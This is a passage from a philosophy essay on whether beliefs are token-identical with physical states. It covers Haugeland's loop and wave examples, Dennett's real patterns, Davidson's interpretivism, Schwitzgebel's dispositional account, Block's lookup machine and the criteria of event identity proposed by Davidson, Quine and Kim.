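- **The whole 5 cm rise.** The wave from the right has just as good a claim to this. If each arrival were identical with the rise, the two arrivals would be identical with each other, but one wave came from the left and the other from the right.
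- **The first 3 cm of the rise.** Both waves were lifting the water from the beginning, so there is no reason to give the first 3 cm to one of them and the last 2 cm to the other.
- **Three-fifths of the movement at every moment.** We can certainly divide 5 into 3 and 2, but we can also divide it into 4 and 1. Nothing about the movement of the water at that spot makes one division the right one.

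Now suppose that the wave from the right is a trough that would lower the water by 3 cm. It cancels the crest from the left, so the water under the cork neither rises nor falls. (The water may still move sideways, but both waves contribute to that motion too.) Both waves have reached the cork, as we can see when they continue to the far sides of the pond. But neither wave's arrival can be identical with a rise or fall of the water under the cork, because the water there doesn't rise or fall.

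The waves still supervene on the water, because the position and movement of all the water in the pond determine how many waves there are, how high they are and where they are going. But each wave's arrival at the cork can't be paired with its own bit of movement in the water below.

### From physics to beliefs

Haugeland then asks why token identity should hold between psychology and physics if it doesn't even hold between one level of physics and another. Brandom describes this as an argument against the plausibility of token identity, and it can't be more than that. Many large-scale events do seem to be identical with small-scale ones. For example, it is hard to see what a candle's burning could be apart from wax vapour reacting with oxygen. A single exception refutes the general rule that large-scale events are always identical with small-scale ones, but it leaves open whether beliefs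 are exceptions too.

Beliefs somewhat resemble waves. Suppose a woman wants milk, which by itself would send her to the shop, but she also believes the shop is shut, so she stays in her chair. Her sitting still cannot be divided into a part that belongs to the desire and a part that belongs to the belief.

However, identity theorists identify beliefs and desires with states or events in the brain that help to produce behaviour, not with the behaviour itself. These states or events might be separate even when their effects are not. Two people pushing on opposite sides of a door may fail to move it, but they are still distinct people. The comparison with waves works only if beliefs are mixed together in the brain as well as in their effects, and an example from a pond can't show whether they are.

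Waves are also easier to separate than beliefs. Physicists have equations that describe how each wave moves, and with enough information about the whole pond they can work out which two waves are crossing. Nobody has a physical theory that does this for beliefs. So if identity is in doubt for waves, it should be in at least as much doubt for beliefs.

Haugeland's argument also affects many functionalists, who call the various physical bases of a mental state its realisers. Kim had recommended separate reductions for humans, reptiles and Martians, and Brandom objects that the realiser might differ for each person at each time, not just for each species. But even if they accept this much variation, these functionalists still assume token identity, because they think that whenever someone has a belief, some physical item inside them realises it. If Haugeland is right, there may be no such item,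 and a neuroscientist would then be mistaken to look for one, however much variation she allowed.

### The reply from sums and complex events

The obvious reply for identity theorists is that a loop could be several points rather than one. The upper loop of the 8 could be the sum of its eight points, where a "sum" is whatever some things make up together, even if they are scattered. The lower loop would be the sum of a different eight and the outer loop the sum of twelve, so no two loops would be identical. A belief could likewise be the sum of very many neural events.

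This reply does not affect the logic of Haugeland's proof, because no loop is a point. But it makes the proof much less interesting, since hardly anyone has claimed that a belief is identical with a single particle.

Haugeland's defenders can answer by comparing how long the loop and the sum last. If someone turns off the display, the eight points and their sum still exist, but the loop doesn't, because none of the points is dark. The sum outlasts the loop, so they can't be identical. Brandom (2006), in *Naturalism*, quotes a similar argument by Putnam about people. The atoms in your body existed a thousand years ago, so their sum did too. If you were that sum, you would also have existed then.

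The identity theorist can respond by choosing a different sum. Instead of the eight points throughout their history, take only the period when they are all dark. That sum starts and stops exactly when the loop does. The same method works for things that move. If the 8 scrolls across a larger display, its upper loop consists first of some points and then of others, and the sum can include each point for just as long as it is part of the loop. Differences in duration don't refute this version of the reply. (Whether the loop could have consisted of different points is a separate and harder question.)

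Sums can also deal with much of the difficulty about waves. The identity theorist can identify each wave's crossing with the sum of all the movements of water along its path. The two sums are distinct even though both include the movement of the water under the cork, just as the upper and lower loops of the 8 are distinct even though they share three points. The arrival of a wave remains awkward if it means only what happens at the cork at that moment. The identity theorist would have to say that the arrival also includes some of the wave's approach, which is slightly odd but not absurd.

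### Which sum would a belief be?

There are too many possible sums. Our fifteen points have 32,767 different sums, even if we ignore time, and only a few of these could form a loop. We can find the right ones because we have a rule for what counts as a loop, but we have no such rule for the belief that the shop is shut. It isn't clear whether the sum should include whatever stores the woman's memory of the notice, or whatever lets her understand the word "shut", or the neural activity that goes on while she naps.

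If many slightly different sums are equally good candidates for a belief, the belief can't be identical with all of them, because they aren't identical with each other, and choosing one would be arbitrary. But Everest has no exact boundary, so many slightly different collections of rock are equally good candidates for the mountain, and nobody concludes that Everest isn't physical. The lack of a single best candidate may therefore show only that our word for a thing is vague. To show more than that, Haugeland's defenders would have to argue that the candidates for a belief aren't even roughly the same, so that one theorist might reasonably choose a small group of neurons and another the whole brain.

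The sum need not extend beyond the woman's skin, even if what she believes depends partly on her surroundings, as Putnam's story about the distant planet suggests. Gibbons explains why in *Identity Without Supervenience*. When we say what someone is thinking, we describe an event by its relations to things outside the person, but the event itself can still be entirely inside. Similarly, a lottery ticket wins because of a draw that took place somewhere else, but the ticket itself is a piece of paper in somebody's pocket.

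Gibbons's position is almost the reverse of Haugeland's. Gibbons holds that thoughts are neurological events, but that what they are about does not supervene on the thinker's internal physical properties. Haugeland accepts supervenience on the physical facts about the whole world, but denies that mental states are identical with physical states. However, Gibbons discusses thoughts that someone is currently having. A belief that lasts all afternoon, including during a nap, is harder to identify with a neurological event, and Haugeland's arguments apply best to beliefs of this kind.

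Haugeland's defenders could instead insist that a loop and its sum are different things, even when they are in the same place at the same time. They could then accept only a weaker kind of supervenience. We can test for supervenience by pairing the things in one world with the things in another. A strict version says that every pairing that preserves all the physical facts must also preserve the other facts.

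We can compare the display with itself, pairing the loop with the sum and the sum with the loop. The two cover exactly the same points, so this pairing preserves all the facts about points. But it pairs the loop with something that isn't a loop, so the strict version is false. A looser version requires only that if some pairing preserves the physical facts, then some pairing, perhaps a different one, preserves the other facts. The example doesn't refute that version, because we can also pair each thing with itself.

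The same problem arises for a statue and the lump of clay it is made from, and *Global supervenience and identity* concludes that the difference between varieties of global supervenience is crucial in that case. For beliefs, the looser version would mean that the physical facts determine which beliefs exist, but not which of two things that are exactly alike physically is the belief.

### What is a physical individual?

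Whether Haugeland's arguments succeed depends on what counts as a physical individual. Brandom reports that Putnam wondered whether "token identity" has any clear definition at all, and notes that words such as "thing" and "item" don't by themselves tell us what to count as one and the same. The phrase "some physical state or event" has the same weakness. It could mean at least three things:

| A physical individual is ... | Are loops and waves physical individuals? | What it would mean for a belief to be one |
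|---|---|---|
| one of the smallest items, such as a particle or a single point | No | The belief is a single basic item, which almost nobody thinks |
| anything that a physical science can pick out and follow in its own terms | Waves are, and loops are if the science has a rule for closed chains | A science could say where the belief starts and stops without first asking what the person believes |
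| any sum of particles, over any period | Yes | The belief occupies some region for some time, however scattered |

If only the smallest items count as physical individuals, Haugeland is right about loops and waves, but he has refuted a view that hardly anyone holds. If any sum counts, loops and waves are physical individuals and both his arguments fail. But token identity would then be a very weak thesis, because a sum can consist of a neuron, a grain of sand and a minute in the life of a star. Being identical with some sum therefore doesn't show that a belief belongs to the subject matter of physics or neuroscience.

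The middle option makes the dispute most interesting. Fodor's language of thought meets its standard, because a neuroscientist could in principle identify an inner sentence by its shape and follow it from one inference to the next without knowing what it means. Fodor would still need the meaning to say which belief it is. Davidson's original claim that physical terms could single out each mental event comes close to meeting the standard, but his later version does not.

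On this reading, the wave case does not refute token physicalism, because physics describes both waves and their arrivals. The case does undermine the assumption that whatever depends on small physical items must be one of those items or match one small-scale event. Someone who believes in token identity without having a particular candidate in mind is probably relying on that assumption. If the physical facts fix what she believes, she may infer that the belief must be one of the physical items involved.

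Haugeland therefore shows that we can't infer token identity from supervenience, and he gives a reason not to assume token identity. But he hasn't ruled out that neuroscience will find a way to pick out individual beliefs. If it did, the logic of the loop model would still be correct, but beliefs would be more like the electrician's lamps.

### Can physics be general without token identity?

One of the main reasons for holding token identity is to preserve the generality of physics, so anyone who rejects it needs to address that concern another way. Fodor wanted physics to be general in the sense that every event covered by the laws of any science is a physical event. He explains that reductionists could guarantee this by reading their bridge laws as identities between events. Token physicalism keeps those identities without the bridge laws.

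Horgan's *Token physicalism, supervenience, and the generality of physics* (1981) took up the same issues a year before "Weak Supervenience" came out. The phrase "generality of physics" comes from Fodor. Token physicalism and supervenience support different ideas of what it means for physics to be general.

A stock-market crash involves traders, cables, computers and an enormous number of separate transactions. According to token physicalism, the crash is a physical event, so the laws of physics apply to it directly. If we accept only supervenience, the laws of physics apply to the particles in the traders and the machines, and nothing about the market could have been different without some physical difference. But there may be no single event, described by physics, that is the crash.

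A physicalist may not need anything more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes physicalists as holding that things which don't seem physical at first, such as minds and societies, are either physical or supervene on the physical. By that description, Haugeland can deny that beliefs are identical with physical states and still be a physicalist. But "physics fixes everything" is a weaker claim than "everything is physical", and it won't satisfy someone who wants the stronger one.

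Haugeland's "Ontological Supervenience" appeared in a 1984 collection on supervenience edited by Horgan. Its title refers to ontology, the study of what exists, which goes beyond the comparison of true sentences that "Weak Supervenience" relies on. A physicalist who gives up token identity but accepts that beliefs exist has to say in what sense they are nothing in addition to the physical.

Arranging the points is enough to make the loops, and we can see why because we know what a loop is. Similarly, the movement of the water is all it takes for there to be a wave.

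Beliefs are more difficult because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have one. Brandom describes the debate as swinging between kinds of reduction that are probably false and kinds of supervenience that are too weak to be interesting, and cites Horgan's summary of the arguments that supervenience can be too weak. Haugeland avoids the first problem, but to avoid the second he needs an account of belief that explains why the physical facts fix what people believe, as the definition of a loop explains why the points fix the loops. He returned to the relation between patterns and the things that make them up in a later essay, "Pattern and Being".

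## Beliefs as patterns or conditions of the whole agent

Haugeland still needs an account of belief on which the physical facts settle what someone believes without each belief having its own physical item. Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and Eric Schwitzgebel have each developed a view that might provide one. On all three views, "she believes the shop is shut" can be true because of how she acts, speaks and is inclined to react, whether or not anything inside her corresponds to that belief.

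### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out how current will flow through its circuits. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the machine will do what its programmers built it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the machine knows where the pieces are, wants to win and will therefore choose a good move. The intentional stance is the riskiest, because the program may play badly, but it is the only one an opponent has time to use.

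We constantly take the intentional stance towards each other. Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that we can easily predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him. We would have no hope of predicting this by tracing light from the brick to his eye and then signals through his nerves. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs, and there is nothing more to having them.

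Dennett argues that beliefs are more than a convenient fiction by comparing them to centres of gravity. The centre of gravity of a ring doughnut is in the hole, so nobody could find it by cutting up the dough, but its location still helps to explain when the doughnut will tip over. Dennett contrasts this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no scientific use.

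### What makes a pattern real

Dennett needs a test that distinguishes beliefs from idle inventions. His test is about patterns, and he introduces it with six printed rectangles, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program made every row alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, producing five black squares in each rectangle, and then changed some of the dots at random.

Suppose nine of the 900 dots in one rectangle break the rule, and you want to send someone an exact copy. You could send every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Or you could state the rule, which is short, and list the exceptions. Ten bits can pick out any dot, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the nine exceptions take 90 bits. With more noise there are more exceptions, and you save less. In the noisiest of the six rectangles you would save nothing, and nobody can see any squares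 in it.

According to Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every dot, even if nobody has found that description. If you converted one of the noisier rectangles into a string of letters and digits, hardly anyone would suspect that it contained squares, but the pattern would still be there.

A description of a pattern often doesn't need to be exact to be useful. "Black squares with 25% noise" leaves out which dots are wrong, but you could still make money by using it to bet on the next dot. Dennett thinks ascribing beliefs works the same way, since it gives us good predictions with little effort, though with some errors. Astrologers also describe elaborate patterns, but he remarks that the only people who have got rich from them did so by selling them rather than betting on them.

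One objection is that the test is too easy to pass. McAllister argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) that if any pattern in the data is real, all of them are. Certainly, a rule that fits the data only a little better than chance may still save a few bits. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern in a full sense, a short computer program can do the interpreting.

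The stricter test would exclude a case from *Reading for Feburary* (2016), an online discussion started by a contributor called Streetlight. Someone plans a game of chess in his head and decides that each ring of his telephone counts as the next move. The telephone isn't playing chess, because the game exists only in his interpretation of the rings. By contrast, interpreting the woman as believing that the shop is shut depends on what she does.

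### Gliders and chess players

Dennett takes his next example from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is played by nobody in particular: you set up a grid of squares, each either on or off, and watch what happens. At every tick of a clock, a square with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A square with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, and every other square will be off. Here is a small shape called a glider:

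```
Start          Four ticks later
○ ● ○ ○        ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ● ○        ○ ○ ● ○
● ● ● ○        ○ ○ ○ ●
○ ○ ○ ○        ○ ● ● ●
```

The same shape has reappeared one place down and one place to the right, although no square has moved and only one of the five that were on at the start is on at the end. Anyone who thinks of the shape as a single moving object can predict that after 400 ticks it will be 100 places down and 100 to the right, without working out what any square will do. The prediction can fail, for example if the glider runs into an "eater", a shape that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

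An identity theorist can treat the glider as a sum of squares, like the upper loop of the scrolling 8. This is harder for a chess player. The grid can hold a working computer, so in principle someone could build one that plays chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the Game of Life, estimated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside it would need about 10¹³ squares. If each square were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

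The display would look like a haze of dots to someone who didn't know what it was. Someone who knew that it was playing chess could predict its next output by looking for a good move, without calculating trillions of squares through many thousands of ticks. It might be true, and very useful to know, that the machine wants to protect its queen. But as with the program that got its queen out early, no group of squares need be this desire.

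### Does the pattern need a matching pattern inside?

Fodor thinks the pattern we see in people's behaviour is a blurred version of a much clearer pattern of sentences in the brain. Dennett made his six rectangles in a similar way, using a program that first drew perfect squares and then added noise.

But Dennett also made some rectangles in almost the opposite way. He began with a blur in which black dots were most common around five evenly spaced centres. The program then repeatedly chose three dots in a column at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp edges, although no step specified squares.

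Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland suggest that language has a similar effect on beliefs. Words are separate items, so when the woman tells her neighbour about the shop, she has to choose between "shut", "probably shut" and a few other phrases. Her brain may be in a much more complicated condition that none of these phrases fits exactly. We hear a definite sentence and assume an equally definite state behind it.

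Dennett acknowledges that this doesn't refute Fodor. He thinks only that Fodor has gone beyond the evidence. The two kinds of rectangle look alike at a glance, but we can tell them apart up close because the second process sometimes puts an edge slightly out of place. A closer look at brains might likewise show whether Fodor is right, but the success of everyday predictions alone can't.

### Two interpretations of one person

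If a belief is part of a pattern, two people might find different patterns in the same person. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each work out a full set of beliefs and desires for a woman called Ella and use it to predict her actions. They mostly agree, and when a prediction fails, each treats it as noise. But on one occasion Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

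Even if Brown is right about this, Dennett does not think it follows that Brown has the better interpretation. Jones may have been right on just as many other occasions, such as when Brown misjudged what Ella would order in a restaurant. If their successes show no regularity that either could use to improve, there may be no fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs. Examining Ella's brain just before she acted would have supported Brown's prediction, but Dennett replies that both observers had chosen to ignore such details.

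Some interpretations are wrong, and an interpreter who needs a more far-fetched story after every failure should give up. Dennett's case also depends on stipulating that neither observer can ever improve. In practice, we would usually ask Ella or watch her for longer. Dennett claims only that doing so may not always settle the matter.

That is enough to cause trouble for token identity. If Ella's decision was a particular event in her brain, it seems the event either happened or didn't, so Brown and Jones can't have equally good accounts of what she decided. A defender of token identity can reply that the brain contains exactly the fact Dennett thinks is missing.

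### Haugeland's "Pattern and Being"

In "Pattern and Being" (1993, also in *Having Thought*), Haugeland objects that Dennett uses "pattern" in two ways. Sometimes Dennett means an arrangement of simpler elements, such as dots, that exists whether or not anyone notices it. At other times he means something an observer can recognise. The two senses may not coincide, because we can recognise a friend's face without first recognising the elements that make it up.

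Haugeland also expects more of recognition than Dennett does. *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* quotes a passage in which he contrasts recognising something with merely responding to it. A smoke alarm may go off because of a fire or steam from a shower. When steam sets it off, we can describe what it responded to as steam, small particles, or a change inside its sensor, and nothing about the response makes one description more correct than the others. But someone who thinks she recognises a friend across the street can be wrong, because there is a definite person she takes herself to be seeing.

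We therefore need something that makes the object definite, and Haugeland thinks standards do this. His model is chess, where nothing is a bishop apart from the rules, which include the rule that bishops move diagonally. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains that a player needs both the everyday skill of recognising and moving the pieces and the skill of telling whether what happens on the board accords with the rules. If a bishop seems to move straight ahead, she knows something is wrong. Perhaps the piece is really a rook, or her opponent has cheated.

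For beliefs, the standard is rationality, much as it is for Davidson. When someone's actions don't fit a belief we have ascribed to her, we have to reconsider what she believes or what she is doing. If nothing she did ever made sense, we would stop ascribing beliefs to her.

This need not make beliefs a matter of convention, because even though people can invent a standard, as they did the rules of chess, they can't decide whether things will meet it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and found another planet, Neptune, that was pulling on it. When Mercury also strayed, they found no such planet, and physicists eventually had to replace the laws.

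Haugeland's view helps to explain why he rejects token identity. If something is a belief only because of its place in a rational pattern, a neuroscientist can't first find the belief in the brain and then ask how it fits into the person's life. But a bishop in an ordinary chess game also depends on the rules, and there is still a piece of wood on the board. In blindfold chess, where players call out their moves, there is a real bishop on a particular square but no piece of wood. So even if Haugeland is right about standards, we still have to find out whether each belief has a particular internal state corresponding to it, as the ordinary bishop has its piece of wood, or has none, like the bishop in blindfold chess.

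In his reply, *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) concedes that he had confused the reality of a pattern with the reality of its elements. But he thinks the definition of randomness already connects his two uses of "pattern". Any series that isn't random contains a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if that observer would have to be the whole universe. By "recognise" he meant only being able to tell things apart.

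He also denies that we have to recognise the elements first. The written words "boat" and "coat" differ only in their first letters. But someone may recognise a distant word as "boat" from its context, and only then make out the "b". Someone else might learn to recognise the whole word without knowing any letters.

This answers the point about elements well, but it doesn't deal with mistakes. A device that can tell "boat" from "coat" need not be wrong about anything when it reacts to "goat". Dennett can say that a mistaken interpretation predicts badly, but that doesn't help when two interpretations predict equally well. He also refuses to say what kind of thing a pattern is until philosophers agree about smiles, voices and centres of gravity. This reasonably avoids an endless dispute, but it leaves open Haugeland's question of what it is for beliefs to exist.

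### Davidson's comparison with measurement

Davidson also holds interpretivism, the view that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, given one's behaviour and situation. He asks how an interpreter could begin to understand a speaker without knowing anything in advance about the speaker's language or beliefs.

What people say depends on both what they believe and what they mean by their words. In one of Davidson's examples, a two-masted sailing boat called a ketch goes by, and your friend admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its second mast in a different place. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" for ketches. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, and then look for the meanings and beliefs that make the best sense of everything the speaker says and does. Davidson thinks that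 a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what someone believes.

More than one interpretation may fit all the evidence. W.V. Quine had argued that this could happen with translation, and called it indeterminacy. Davidson was not alarmed by it, and in a passage that Dennett quotes, he compares the different interpretations to different temperature scales, such as Fahrenheit and Celsius.

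When we say that a bag of flour weighs two kilograms, we use a number to describe its weight, but the number isn't in the bag. We could describe the same weight with a different number, as about 4.4 pounds. In the same way, we can use our own sentence "the shop is shut" to describe the woman's state of mind, and that sentence needn't be anywhere in her head.

The comparison also suggests a way to decide which differences between interpretations matter. A rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where it goes from 50 to 68, so the doubling depends on the choice of scale. But a rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale (36 and 18 degrees in Fahrenheit). The real facts about temperature are the ones that hold on every good scale. Similarly, Davidson can say that a person's beliefs are as definite as what all the good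 interpretations have in common.

Dennett objects that switching between the two scales never changes a prediction, whereas Brown and Jones predict different things. Whether he is right depends on whether such a stable disagreement is possible, and Ella's case describes one but doesn't show that it could happen. Even if it could, most everyday beliefs would be unaffected. For example, any reasonable interpretation of the woman who read the notice, turned round and warned her neighbour will include the belief that the shop is shut.

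The comparison with measurement is a better argument against sentences in the head than against token identity. There is no number in the bag of flour, but its weight is a physical property. Similarly, our sentences only measure the woman's state of mind, but that state could still be physical.

### Beliefs without vehicles

Davidson holds that every mental event is a physical event, but he treats beliefs as something we measure with sentences, not as items in the head. These claims are compatible because his argument for token identity covers events, not lasting states. Saying that a woman has believed for hours that the shop is shut may simply describe her, as saying that she is tall or in debt does.

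Brandom lists Davidson and McDowell among the philosophers who deny that beliefs have vehicles. The vehicle of a written sentence is its ink, which you can describe without knowing what the sentence means. According to these philosophers, you can specify a belief only by its content, as the belief that things are a certain way.

Brandom therefore warns that the phrase "token belief" can beg the question. Suppose the woman believes that the shop is shut, briefly doubts it, and is then reassured. It isn't clear whether she has had one token belief or two, and there are no ink marks to count, as there are with written words. Someone who asks which brain state is her token belief has already assumed that there is a particular item to identify.

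This is in some tension with Davidson's further claim that every mental event has a physical description, which specifies the event without mentioning its content. The distinction between events and states removes most of the tension, but Brandom doubts that the distinction is sharp. If the woman's coming to believe that the shop is shut is a physical event in her brain, it is natural to expect the event to leave something behind, and to call that the belief. Davidson can answer that the event changes her in many ways at once, so the belief need not be located where the event happened, just as being married is not a state located where the wedding took place.

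Brandom mentions that beliefs might also lack vehicles in the sense that they are states of whole persons, so that no belief is identical with a state of anything smaller. We likewise say that a person, rather than some part of the person, wins an election or owes money. Lynne Rudder Baker defended such a view in her 1995 book *Explaining Attitudes*. She argued that whether someone has a belief depends on what that person would do, say and think in various circumstances, and that we have no good reason to identify the belief with a brain state.

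The two senses are independent. Even if beliefs belong to whole persons, each could still be a physical condition of the whole person, as tension is a condition of the whole guitar string. Ruling that out requires the stronger claim that no physical description picks out the belief at all.

### Beliefs as dispositions

Schwitzgebel gives a more detailed account of what it takes for a whole person to have a belief. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he argues that to believe something is to have, more or less, the dispositions that we associate with believing it. A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way in certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when dropped.

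Earlier philosophers who linked belief to dispositions, such as Gilbert Ryle, concentrated on behaviour. Schwitzgebel adds tendencies to think and to feel, so the woman's staying at home and her surprise at seeing a customer come out both count. No single tendency is essential. She might lie to her neighbour, or go to the shop anyway to look in the window, and we would excuse these exceptions once we knew the reason.

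This account deals well with people who only partly fit the description. Suppose the woman reads a notice that the shop will be shut all week and tells everyone about it. But on each of the next three mornings she sets off for the shop and is halfway down the street before she remembers. On Fodor's view, the sentence "the shop is shut" is either in her belief box or not, and he would probably say that it is there but she sometimes fails to use it. Schwitzgebel would say that she is in between, and that once we have described what she does, says and feels, there is no further question about whether she really believes it.

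Both descriptions fit her behaviour, so the case doesn't refute Fodor. But it shows that we can give a full and useful account of her without deciding what is stored in her brain.

Dispositionalism is also compatible with token identity. A glass is fragile because of the way its molecules hold together, and some philosophers, including Armstrong, say that its fragility just is that molecular structure. Someone who agrees can say that a belief is whatever physical condition gives a person the right tendencies. Others reply that fragility is only the fact that the glass would break, which the structure explains but is not identical to. So dispositionalists can disagree about token identity. Since the tendencies that go with one belief also depend on the person's other beliefs and desires, the physical condition might be most of the brain.

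### Block's lookup machine

All these views make belief depend heavily on how a person behaves or would behave. Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* attacked that idea by describing a machine that behaves intelligently but produces its behavior in the wrong way to count as intelligent.

The number of different messages that someone could type in an hour-long conversation is huge but finite, so programmers could in principle write down every possible conversation of that length in which one side always replies sensibly. They could then store the list in a machine. When a judge typed an opening remark, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with it and type the next line. When the judge replied, the machine would look for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

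The machine would do as well as an intelligent person for the whole hour. Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because it only looks things up. If the machine has no beliefs either, then being predictable from the intentional stance isn't enough to have beliefs.

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge chooses from only a thousand remarks at each turn, there are 1,000²⁷ = 10⁸¹ possible sequences of the judge's remarks over twenty-seven turns, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett stresses limits of this kind. In practice, anything that can keep up a sensible conversation must be doing something much cleverer than looking up answers, so good conversation is good evidence of belief. Block can accept this, because he was asking what belief is, and for that purpose it is enough that the machine is possible in principle.

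Dennett's defenders could also say that the beliefs belong to the programmers. When a letter gives sensible advice, we credit the person who wrote it, not the paper, and the machine is in effect an enormous collection of letters written in advance. This seems right, and Block also credits the programmers with the intelligence. But the judge can't tell from the conversation whether the machine's replies are new or prepared, so an interpretivist who makes this argument has to admit that a thing's history or inner workings help determine whether it has beliefs.

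Davidson argued in the 1980s that meaning depends on history. A perfect copy of him, created by a lightning strike in a swamp, would not mean anything by its words, because it would never have learned them from contact with the things they are about. By the same argument, a machine that had never had any contact with shops would not mean anything by its words about them. Schwitzgebel can say that the machine lacks many of the right dispositions, since it presumably feels no surprise and never sets out to buy milk. Block's supporters could then imagine a robot whose movements are controlled by a similar lookup table, and Schwitzgebel would have to rely mainly on the claim that the robot has no feelings.

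Perhaps the best reply is to accept that inner workings matter and ask how much. If a person learns that the shop has reopened, the news changes what she will say and do in many situations. No single change does this in Block's machine, because its programmers had to prepare and store every reply separately. We could therefore require a believer to use information flexibly, as the person does. That would exclude the machine without requiring a separate inner item for each belief, because a brain that worked like a single large map could also use information flexibly. Nor are separate items enough for belief, since the machine has a separate entry for everything it could say about the shop and still doesn't believe that the shop is shut.

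## When do a mental and a physical description name one event?

Token identity implies that "her decision to go home" and some neuroscientific description pick out a single event. To check such a claim, we need to know what would make it true. W.V. Quine's slogan "No entity without identity" means that we shouldn't talk about things of some kind unless we can make sense of saying that this one and that one are the same. A criterion of identity is a rule for when two descriptions pick out the same thing. For example, two descriptions pick out the same set if the sets they describe have the same members. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, argues that the identity theory needs some way of telling when two descriptions name the same event.

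### One act or several?

A man comes home, flips a switch, lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. According to Davidson, the man has done only one thing, which we can describe in several ways. "Alerting the burglar" describes it by one of its effects, the burglar's becoming alert, which is a separate event.

Terence Parsons objected that if one event is both a turning on and an alerting, and is of both the light and the burglar, it seems to follow that the man turned on the burglar and alerted the light. Davidson replied that "he alerted the burglar" means that he did something that caused the burglar to be alert. This mentions the burglar in describing the effect, so it does not follow that the man alerted the light.

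In 1969 Davidson proposed that events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and the same effects. In symbols, where x, y and z are events:

x = y if and only if, for every z, (z caused x ↔ z caused y) and (x caused z ↔ y caused z)

Mellor (1998), in *Events and facts*, applies this rule to the mind, so that a headache and a brain event are one event if they share all their causes and effects. Davidson thought this would often be the best evidence for such an identity.

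The rule looks circular because causes and effects are themselves events. Davidson pointed out that it is not circular in form, since no identity sign appears to the right of "if and only if". But it is hard to use without already knowing the answer. For example, suppose someone flips a switch, which causes a bulb to light up, and thereby alerts a burglar. To apply the rule, we need to know whether alerting the burglar also caused the bulb to light up. It did if the alerting and the flipping were the same event, but presumably not if they were two events.

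The same problem arises with minds. Suppose a pain causes a decision to sit down, and brain event B₁ causes brain event B₂. The pain can be B₁ only if B₁ also caused the decision, which it did if the decision is B₂. But the claim that the decision is B₂ is another identity claim of the kind we were trying to check. A materialist who believes in one chain of events and a dualist who believes in two parallel chains can both apply the rule without contradicting themselves.

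### Same place, same time

Quine criticised the causal rule, and in 1985 Davidson gave it up. He accepted Quine's alternative, that events are identical if they occupy the same place at the same time.

Davidson had earlier doubted this rule because of cases like a metal ball that warms up and rotates through 35 degrees during the same minute. The warming and the rotation seem to be two events, but they happen in the same place at the same time. He suggested that both might be identical with the total movement of the ball's particles during that minute. That is hard to accept, since the warming might melt some wax on the ball while the rotation throws off a fly. Jonathan Bennett's *Précis of Events and their Names* (1991) raises a similar problem about someone who starts a cold during a swim.

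The rule has a further problem with mental events. Davidson says that we locate a mental event by locating the person. For example, someone who asks where the infinitesimal calculus was invented wants to know where its inventor was. But on that scale a woman's decision is in the same place as her digestion, so we need a more exact location. Davidson finds one by looking for the smallest part of a thing such that a change in that part is identical with the event. This works well for a dent in a car door. To use it for a decision, we would first have to know which change in her brain the decision was, which is what we wanted to use the rule to find out.

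Timing can also make it hard to tell whether two descriptions name one event. Davidson imagines pouring poison into a spaceship's water tank on Earth. The traveller drinks the water on Mars and dies. If the killing is the pouring, it is over long before the victim dies. Davidson at first accepted this consequence but later abandoned that solution. There is a similar dispute about when the man alerted the burglar if the burglar takes ten seconds to notice the light. We can't compare the times of two events until we know when each one ends.

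Sharing a place and time may also be too weak a test of whether two descriptions name one event. Hemmo and Shenker, in *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism*, describe Davidson's events as having no properties except their position until a description sorts them into kinds. If that is right, nothing else could distinguish a decision from a neural change at the same place and time. Their identity then follows almost automatically and tells us little about how minds are related to brains.

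### Kim's rule

Jaegwon Kim takes an event to be an object's having a property at a time. He writes it [x, P, t], where x is the object, P the property and t the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* gives his criterion of identity:

[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t′] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′

Flipping a switch, lighting a room and alerting a burglar are different properties, since people often do one without the others. So by Kim's rule, the man took part in three events, even if they all happened at once. Kim also holds that Brutus's stabbing Caesar and his killing Caesar were two events, and he points out that explaining why Brutus stabbed Caesar does not explain why he killed him.

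Bennett thinks Kim's argument from explanation confuses events with facts. "Quisling's betraying Norway" names a fact, while "Quisling's betrayal of Norway" names an event. The fact that the man flipped the switch is certainly different from the fact that he alerted the burglar, and only the first can be explained by what he wanted. But both facts could hold because of a single act. This is a good reply to Kim, though it doesn't prove that there was only one act.

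Kim's rule avoids the circularity because it doesn't mention other events. But it makes the identity of events depend on the identity of properties, which is a problem for anyone who wants token identity without type identity:

1. The woman's decision is [the woman, deciding to go home, noon].
2. The neural event is [the woman, N, noon], where N is some neural property.
3. So the decision is the neural event only if deciding to go home is the same property as N.

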